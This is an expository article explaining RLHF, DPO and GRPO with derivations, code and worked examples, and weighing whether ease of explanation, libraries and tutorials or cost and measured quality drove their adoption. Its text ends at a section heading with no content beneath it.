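# How tutorials, software libraries and courses shaped which alignment techniques industry adopted

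## What RLHF and its successors do, and who adopts them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. It is a form of post-training, meaning all the training a model gets after its first, much longer training on large amounts of text. OpenAI made RLHF widely known in 2022, with its InstructGPT models in January and ChatGPT in November. Two later techniques do a similar job with fewer parts. Researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024.

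Researchers have proposed many other methods for the same job, but most found few users. Many engineers first learned about the successful ones from a blog post, a course or a software library's documentation rather than the original papers. It is unclear whether those materials influenced which methods industry adopted or only reflected choices it had already made.

### From predicting text to answering

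OpenAI first trained GPT-3, the model underlying InstructGPT, only to predict the next word of text from the internet. When OpenAI gave it the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. A lecture slide from Linköping University (2024) reproduces this example. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues the prompt as if it were text on a random web page. On a web page, such a line may well be part of a list of similar lines.

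*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages that turned this text predictor into an assistant. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some they wrote themselves. For the moon prompt, a contractor would write two or three sentences that a child could follow. Training then raises the probability that the model produces those words after that prompt.

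Writing good answers is slow, and comparing answers is often easier, so the second stage collects preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Suppose that after SFT the model gives two answers to the moon prompt. Answer A describes how people flew to the Moon, walked about and came home, while answer B lists dates and the rocket's thrust. A contractor marks A as chosen and B as rejected.

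These choices train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as a ratio of exponentials, which simplifies to

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

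Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers the first. The left side, $p$, is the probability of that preference. The two answers' scores are $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.88. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88.

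Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. It does this by reducing the average loss across pairs, where the loss for each pair is $-\log p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. With the scores above, the moon pair has a loss of 0.13. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

The formula simplifies by giving each answer one score for all raters. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose ratings were not in the training data.

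In the third stage the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits the size of each change to keep training stable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage and no new human labels. The goal, the RLHF objective, is

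$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\theta$ its weights; $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from that collection and answers that the model writes to them.
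- $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with weights $\phi$ that no longer change.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood after SFT.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero if they have not moved.
- $\beta$ is a number that the developer picks. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

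In the moon example, suppose the model writes a new answer, the reward model scores it 3, and the answer is now 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty for this answer is 0.3 and the net reward is 2.7. The KL divergence is the average of such logarithms over the model's answers. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Hugging Face hosts most openly shared models, and its December 2022 blog post *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* warns that without the penalty, training can end in gibberish that still scores well.

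After all three stages, the model answered the moon prompt. It said that "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and that they sent the pictures back for everyone on Earth to see. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

PPO needs four networks at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. Each successor removes one or more of these networks.

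DPO trains the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It uses a single loss function, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective. With DPO, the moon pair would train the assistant itself, making A more probable relative to B than it is under the reference model.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reinforcement learning loop but drops the value model. It scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same prompt. The scores can come from a reward model, as the moon prompt would require, or from a verifiable reward, such as a check that a sum is right or that code passes its tests.

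### What "aligned" means

People call these methods alignment techniques partly because of where they came from. OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, which the company presented in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) as the first use of its alignment research in a product. The team also regarded RLHF as a building block for supervising far more capable future systems. But in *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI called InstructGPT "quite far from fully aligned" and did not expect RLHF alone to align artificial general intelligence.

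In the RLHF objective, $r$ stands for whatever the raters preferred under the instructions they had. The objective has no term for honesty or harm, so what "aligned" means depends on the data.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act on the user's intentions, and in practice they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They took these criteria from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. The criteria can conflict. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors also judged whether an answer was appropriate for a customer assistant, which has more to do with manners than ethics.

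One of the InstructGPT tests shows that a model can be better aligned in the sense of following instructions but worse aligned in the sense of avoiding toxic output. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that prompt, and InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the models were prompted to be toxic.

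Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of particular groups, and they did not claim that these were the right ones. The groups were their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers who wrote the labeling instructions; and the customers who supplied prompts.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" has become a term everyone can endorse because nobody has fixed its meaning. They sort preference datasets by whether raters are asked only which answer is better or are given a named trait such as honesty, and by whether developers write detailed definitions or leave them to the raters. A model trained on any of these datasets can be called aligned, so a company that "aligned" its model with DPO may only have trained it on answers that raters preferred.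 Türkoğlu (2026) cautions in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, that matching human preferences does not establish that a model is truthful or safe.

### Three groups of adopters

Adoption means using a technique to train a model that someone releases or deploys, not just citing the paper or running a demonstration. Three groups of organizations adopt techniques in this sense, and they differ in what they read, what software they use and how much outsiders can find out about them.

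**Frontier labs** train the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their researchers wrote much of the literature. John Schulman and Paul Christiano, who coauthored the InstructGPT paper, didn't need tutorials because Schulman had been lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, and Christiano of a 2017 paper that trained agents on human preferences. The labs also mostly use their own software, though according to Hugging Face, OpenAI released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019.

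Labs now disclose less about training than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, when it published dataset sizes, loss functions and labeling instructions. In the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn to reason "through reinforcement learning" but names no algorithm. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in its constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. Anthropic says crowd workers help with "preference selection", but it also names no algorithm. Anthropic therefore still uses preference data, but it has not made public whether it trains models on that data with PPO, DPO, GRPO or an unpublished method.

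The average transparency score of AI developers also fell, from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the team made several indicators stricter and added new companies.

**Developers of open-weight models**, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, release models that anyone can download and run. They read each other's technical reports and visibly copy each other's methods. Lambert gives several examples in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he has kept updated into 2026. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirrored the training recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained largely on verifiable rewards. In 2026 Xiaomi was the first to document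 a new final training stage that merges several specialist models into one, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a largely similar recipe.

These developers had public software early. In December 2022 Hugging Face listed three active libraries: its own TRL, which trained models with PPO; TRLX, an offshoot of TRL for larger models; and RL4LMs, which offered four reinforcement learning algorithms. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning on a large model still needs far more infrastructure than SFT or DPO, so having a library does not guarantee that a developer of this size will adopt the method.

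Disclosure in this group ranges from complete to almost nonexistent. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, gives the size of every stage: about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. By contrast, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The model's weights can be downloaded, but they do not reveal how Meta trained it.

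**Companies that fine-tune a model for their own use** are the most numerous group and the hardest to observe, because they usually release nothing. Surveys are the main source of evidence about them. In *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), 41% of several hundred engineers said they fine-tune the models they use. SFT was the most popular method, and "a good amount" of respondents named DPO or reinforcement fine-tuning. In a conference talk on the same survey (AI Engineer, 2025), Yaron added that 40% of the answers about technique mentioned LoRA or QLoRA, which cut costs by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

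These figures are probably higher than they would be for industry as a whole. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, ran the survey with Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, so it reached people who already follow the field. Even among them, *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026) found that most adjust a model's behavior by rewriting prompts. Of more than 1,000 respondents, 45% used open-weight models, which includes both those who fine-tune the models and those who run them unmodified.

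Explainers matter most to this group. These are blog posts, newsletters, talks and notebooks that teach a technique to people who have not read the paper. The 2025 survey asked engineers which podcasts and newsletters they learn from at least once a month. TRL also suits these teams because it works directly with models hosted on Hugging Face. They tend to start from the default, which is the method, setting or example dataset that a user gets without choosing another.

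People and techniques move between these groups. Nathan Lambert was first author of the Hugging Face explainer in 2022 and of the Tülu 3 paper in 2024, and then wrote the textbook. A technique can pass from a frontier lab's paper to a tutorial to a company's fine-tuned model, or from a library to an open-weight release. Tutorials could plausibly influence the third group most and the frontier labs least, but there is little evidence for either claim.

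There are four competing explanations for why PPO-based RLHF, DPO and GRPO spread while other techniques did not. The first is that people used techniques that a blog post could explain and a library could run in a few lines. The second is that developers picked whatever gave better measured quality for the money, and tutorials followed those choices. OpenAI held a version of this view in 2022, when it wrote that alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about are "less likely to be adopted in practice". The third is that developers imitated prominent models, adopting RLHF after ChatGPT and GRPO after DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, suggested by the word "alignment", is that developers chose these techniques on evidence that they make models safer.

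## The view that ease of explanation and use drove adoption

By early 2023 anyone could read how OpenAI had built InstructGPT, but reproducing it was hard. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to get open versions of RLHF running when the DPO paper came out. Most models that people called aligned had gone through only SFT. On the view that ease drove adoption, DPO spread because it avoided the difficulty of getting RLHF to run. An engineer could learn the idea from a blog post and run it with much the same software as SFT.

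### What supporters of this view say

Rafailov and colleagues presented ease as an advantage of DPO from the start. They called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and concluded that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier to training more language models from human preferences". They ran into this barrier themselves when comparing DPO with PPO on dialogue. They took a PPO-trained model from the examples that accompany the TRLX library, but could find no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an open base model without any preference training. This is only one model, and they had a rival method to present, but the result fits Lambert's memory of the period.

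In a lecture, Lambert calls DPO "a breakthrough in the accessibility of RLHF and post-training research". In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, he writes that the most impactful thing about DPO and similar methods is that they made experimenting easier. He adds that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that leading models still use DPO-like methods extensively because they are simple.

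That last claim is the best argument for the ease view. If developers chose DPO knowing that it gave slightly worse results, quality can't be why they chose it. But Lambert's idea of simplicity includes being able to change the data and retrain quickly, which is also a matter of cost. He also worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which both used DPO, so he knows more about what his own teams considered than about what other companies did.

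Writers of explainers also emphasized DPO's simplicity. Leon Ericsson, who works with reinforcement learning daily, opened a January 2024 blog post about the DPO paper with "Nobody likes reinforcement learning." Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* that the paper made him feel like giving its authors a standing ovation, and described DPO as "a much simpler alternative to RLHF". His company's explainer, *Human Feedback Without Reinforcement Learning*, called reinforcement learning a "cumbersome step". A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was titled *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*.

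A 2023 summary by the German organization appliedAI, *Direct preference optimization*, credited DPO with "a much simpler training procedure" and "reportedly better performance". It qualified only the performance claim, which early readers would have had to train models to confirm. They could confirm that DPO was simpler by looking at the formula.

### Deriving DPO in four steps

PPO improves a model by trial and error. DPO does not need this search because the optimal solution to the RLHF objective can be derived directly with algebra. Lambert teaches the derivation in four steps.

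The first step finds the optimal policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, and the optimal policy is the one that scores highest on the RLHF objective. For a single prompt $x$, with the KL penalty written out as an average of logarithms, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

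Here $\pi$ can be any policy at all. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Across all possible answers these products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that. The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled probabilities, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The optimal policy is therefore

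$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the two moon-landing answers were the only possible ones, the reference model gave them equal probability, and A scored 3 and B scored 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy would produce A 88% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would raise that percentage.

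Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier researchers with this formula. It was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write, and there are far too many to add up.

The second step writes the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

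The first term measures how much more probable the answer is under the optimal policy than under the reference model. The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so anyone with the optimal policy can work out how it ranks answers without a separate reward model. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this.

The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. What remains is

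$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sum that nobody could compute is gone.

The fourth step turns this probability into a loss. It puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimal policy and, as in reward model training, takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice:

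$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r) \big) \big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the reference model, and the average is over all pairs in the preference data.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this shortcut can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. The proof concerns the ideal solution, so DPO and PPO may still produce different models in practice, where DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and PPO learns from answers the model generates during training.

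### The code and a worked example

In code, the loss takes four lines. This version follows the one in Lambert's lecture, with more descriptive variable names:

```python
model_gap = model_logp_chosen - model_logp_rejected
reference_gap = ref_logp_chosen - ref_logp_rejected
margin = beta * (model_gap - reference_gap)
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

Each `logp` is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole answer, and `F` is a module of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write such code. The four lines don't compute the log-probabilities, but software for SFT already does that. The main addition is a second set of log-probabilities from the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute these once and store them.

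Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin for the moon pair is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of answer A, the chosen one, by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers that of answer B by 3, A becomes about 7 times as probable as it was, and B about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the margin is now 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. The implied chance that a rater would prefer A rises from 50% to 62%.

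The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If A had fallen by 1 and B by 6, the loss would also be 0.474, even though the chosen answer had become less probable. This failure is called likelihood displacement.

DPO also adjusts how strongly each pair affects training. The weight of a pair is σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example. If the model ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the weight would be 0.62, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, which raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting. Unlike DPO, it did not work. When they asked the resulting model to summarize a Reddit post about a relationship, it wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" over and over.

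DPO did not work for everyone straight away, though. According to Lambert, people needed until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings, especially a surprisingly low learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights). The paper's formula and code were public throughout those months, so a short loss function was not enough to make DPO easy in practice. Developers also needed a recipe already shown to work. This gives explainers and libraries a bigger role than the simplest form of the ease view does, because a tutorial can include a working learning rate as well as a derivation.

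Lambert points to a similar method, SLiC-HF, that came out slightly before DPO and also needed no reinforcement learning. He says it failed to catch on because of "a combination of luck and effectiveness", which does not include ease of explanation or use.

He also limits his claim to certain developers. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models. If so, ease should matter most to small teams. But his examples of recent models trained with DPO or something close to it include Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, the last of which comes from NVIDIA, a company with plenty of engineers.

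### Rogers' theory of how innovations spread

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), which brings together research on how people adopt new ideas, lists five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces, and compatibility is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs. The other three, complexity, trialability and observability, correspond most closely to the ease view. All five describe the innovation as potential users perceive it.

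**Complexity** is how difficult people find an innovation to understand and use. An earlier edition, Rogers (1983), compares canasta and television, which spread at different rates through different social classes in the United States. A new canasta player needed detailed instruction from someone who knew the game, while a television owner only had to turn a knob.

PPO is more complicated than DPO because a user has to keep four networks working together, while DPO looks like ordinary supervised training. DPO is easy to run even for someone who misunderstands it. Lambert says that people often assume it does away with the reward model, when it actually learns one implicitly.

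**Trialability** is how far people can try an innovation on a small scale. Rogers' main example is a 1943 study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa. Every farmer interviewed had first planted the seed on only part of the farm, and the typical farmer took years to switch to it entirely.

An engineer with a model that has been through SFT can try DPO by downloading a public preference dataset and changing the loss. If the result is poor, the engineer has lost little. Trying PPO takes more preparation because the engineer needs a source of rewards before training. Small trials of PPO were still possible. Rafailov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, with each method to write positive film reviews.

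**Observability** is how visible the results are to other people. Rogers notes that Californian homes with solar water heaters were often clustered on the same block, where neighbors could see them. Open-weight models also make a technique's results visible, because anyone can download one and test it. Lambert credits two DPO-trained models from fall 2023, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, with opening "the floodgates of post-training research".

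But observability does not clearly favor DPO. No preference-trained model was more visible than ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with PPO. Visible success also gives people a reason to copy whoever achieved it, so observability fits the imitation view at least as well as the ease view.

Rogers found that people also adopt an innovation faster when they can modify it, which he calls re-invention. Farmers could do little to modify hybrid corn, because its vigor lasts only one generation and they had to buy new seed. DPO is much easier to modify, and Lambert describes a "zoo" of variants, many of which change a single line of the loss.

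In a 1968 study of Swedish farmers that Rogers cites, agricultural magazines were enough to spread simple innovations, but farmers relied more on personal contact with an adviser for complex ones. This is only an analogy, but if engineers are similar, a blog post could be enough to spread DPO, while PPO would spread mainly through people who had already made it work. In 2023 many of those people worked at frontier labs, which would be one reason explainers seem to matter more to small companies than to the labs.

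The research behind the theory gives the ease view mixed support. In the studies Rogers reviewed in 1983, the five attributes together explained 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread, but that figure does not show how much of the variation ease explained. Rogers called the evidence on complexity "far from conclusive" and acknowledged that the evidence on trialability was not strong. Tornatzky and Klein's review of 75 studies, which he cites, found the strongest support for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for trialability and observability. In 2003 he singled out relative advantage and compatibility as particularly important.

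Of the three attributes that favor the ease view, only complexity has fairly good support. Relative advantage is closer to the rival view that developers wanted better results for less money, though the two views overlap because Rogers counts convenience as a form of relative advantage. Most of this research studied individuals such as farmers, and Rogers thought that organizations decide differently and usually more slowly.

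The theory also explains only how fast an innovation spreads, not whether people are right to adopt it. Rogers calls it overadoption when people adopt something that experts think they should reject. His example is the CAT scanner, an X-ray machine that images the inside of the body. The United States had 6 in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980. A congressional office found that they had spread "without formal and detailed proof of their safety and efficacy".

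### Papers that influencers share

Rogers observed that most people judge an innovation mainly by the opinions of people like themselves who have already tried it, rather than by scientific studies of its effects. He also found that mass media are good at making people aware of an innovation, while personal contacts are better at persuading them to adopt it. In machine learning, social media accounts that recommend new papers partly fill the role of mass media. If attention drives adoption, papers that these accounts share should do better than similar papers that they do not share.

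Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*. They looked for people on X (formerly Twitter) who had a large audience, regularly posted newly released papers and did not mainly promote their own work. Only two qualified, the user AK and the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared more than 8,000 papers with complete data and Komatsuzaki about 1,200, with considerable overlap.

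The researchers matched each paper an influencer had shared with a similar one that the influencer had not. Both papers had to be free to read, come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and fall into the same bands for number of authors and for the authors' citation records. Among the papers that met these conditions, a computer picked the closest match in topic from the titles and abstracts. This gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

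Papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. Papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches. Weissburg and colleagues summarize this as two to three times as many citations, though the ratio for AK is about 1.7.

The influencers may simply have picked better papers, so the researchers compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs where both papers had them. They found no significant difference. Before correcting for hidden differences between the papers, they estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the most-cited half by 19 percentage points and in the most-cited tenth by 9 points. The 9-point increase is large given that only a tenth of papers can be in that group. When the researchers used the review scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, the estimates shrank but stayed above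 zero.

This correction works only if review scores reflect the same hidden qualities that attract citations. Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and original. They may give little weight to how quickly an engineer could start using the method, which is the quality that matters for the ease view.

Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that only a randomized trial could settle whether sharing causes citations. They cite two earlier trials, which found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They add that AI researchers are much more active on X than researchers in most fields, and that the influencers they studied have many more followers than those in earlier work. Sharing could therefore increase citations in AI even though the trials found no significant effect elsewhere.

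Even if sharing does bring citations, citations don't measure adoption. A company can use DPO for years to fine-tune its own customer service model without publishing a paper that cites it, while a researcher who proposes a replacement for DPO will almost certainly cite it, perhaps without ever releasing a model. In Rogers' terms, a post on X can make someone aware of a method, but that person still has to be persuaded, decide to use it and get it working. The study measured none of these later steps. It also covered AI papers in general, not specifically those on alignment techniques.

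The influencers may also have chosen papers that would have done well anyway. They posted half of the papers within a day of release, when they had little to judge by except the abstract, the authors and the apparent usefulness of the idea. A method that replaces a reinforcement learning loop with a single loss function would stand out on a quick reading, and its simplicity would also appeal to engineers. In that case, simplicity would explain both the post and the later adoption, and the post might have made little difference.

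## The view that cost and measured quality drove adoption

A method with fewer parts is usually cheaper to run as well as easier to explain. The rival view is that developers cared about the cost, and chose whatever method gave them the best test scores for the hardware and staff they had. On this view, they would have chosen DPO even if its derivation had been much longer. Bloggers praised its simplicity because simple methods are pleasant to write about, but their praise did not drive its adoption.

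Unlike the ease view, this view predicts that a company with expert staff would have tried both PPO and DPO and kept the better one without waiting for a tutorial. It also predicts that a method that was easy to explain but expensive to run would have found few users, and that DPO would have appealed most to developers for whom PPO would have been a large part of their costs.

### Memory and computing time

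The memory each model needs gives an estimate of how much hardware DPO saves. If training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 GB during training. Those 16 bytes include 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the change that training calculates for it) and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model of the same size needs only 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB. The estimate assumes that the value model and the reward model are as large as the policy. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results of each calculation, which need more memory depending on how much text the developer processes at once.

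| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 112 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | policy, value model | reference model, reward model | 252 GB |

PPO needs at least four 80 GB processors and DPO two, the same as SFT. Nearly all of the difference comes from the value model, the only network PPO trains besides the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) singles out the value model as a source of extra computation and memory. By this arithmetic, GRPO gets most of DPO's memory saving just by dropping the value model.

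Memory is a weaker reason to avoid PPO for teams that use LoRA. If the added weights come to 1% of the model, DPO needs about 15 GB, since the frozen original model can also serve as the reference model. PPO needs about 44 GB. That is more relative to DPO than before, but both fit on a single 80 GB processor with room for activations.

PPO also takes longer because the model has to keep writing new answers. In *Life after DPO*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) called this step very slow without special software for generating text quickly. A table in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of SFT, and the cost of DPO at 1.5 times. These figures are rough, since the cost of PPO depends heavily on the length of the answers and the software.

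Türkoğlu reproduces OpenAI's computing figures for its largest InstructGPT model. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second. PPO took 60, about 12 times as much, but that added less than 2% to the 3,640 already used to train GPT-3. Using DPO instead of PPO would therefore have saved OpenAI only a small share of the total. A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it pays only for the later stages, so the choice between PPO and DPO can decide most of its computing bill.

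Xu, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University pointed out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (April 2024) that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while DPO often produced the strongest results on academic benchmarks. The cost view fits this split, but the ease view predicts it too, because the companies with the most hardware also employed the people who understood PPO best.

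### Why PPO is hard to get right

PPO requires spending on skilled labor as well as hardware. Developers can get many of its details wrong without seeing an error message, and finding these mistakes takes time. Xu and colleagues measured how much three of these details matter.

The first detail is advantage normalization. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than the value model expected, and PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a constant average and spread, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate an update. The second detail is batch size, the number of examples used in each update. The third is the reference model. The researchers let it slowly follow the policy instead of freezing it throughout training, because a penalty for moving away from the starting point can hold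 the model back on hard tasks.

They added these one at a time to PPO training of a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model. The table gives the share of problems solved, with five attempts per problem on the introductory level of the APPS benchmark and 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
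| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 21.4% |

A team that stopped at basic PPO would have cut its model's APPS score by more than half and could reasonably have concluded that PPO does not work. Xu and colleagues built this basic version on DeepSpeed-Chat, a public library for RLHF, and it already included two other standard techniques for stabilizing the value model's estimates. They note that reinforcement learning researchers commonly use advantage normalization and large batches, but that few people had studied either in RLHF. An engineer who had trained game-playing agents might have been more likely to try them than one who came from language processing.

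The same details made little difference on dialogue. Basic PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.532 to 0.706, and adding all three improvements raised it only to 0.718. So PPO was hardest to use on tasks like programming, where it could also help the most.

Rafailov and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the instability. PPO's updates become very noisy without the value model's estimate of the expected reward, but the value model can be difficult to train. The corresponding term cancels in DPO. In their own comparison on film reviews, they had to rescale PPO's rewards and tune its settings further to improve on the TRLX library's results.

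### DPO against PPO on quality

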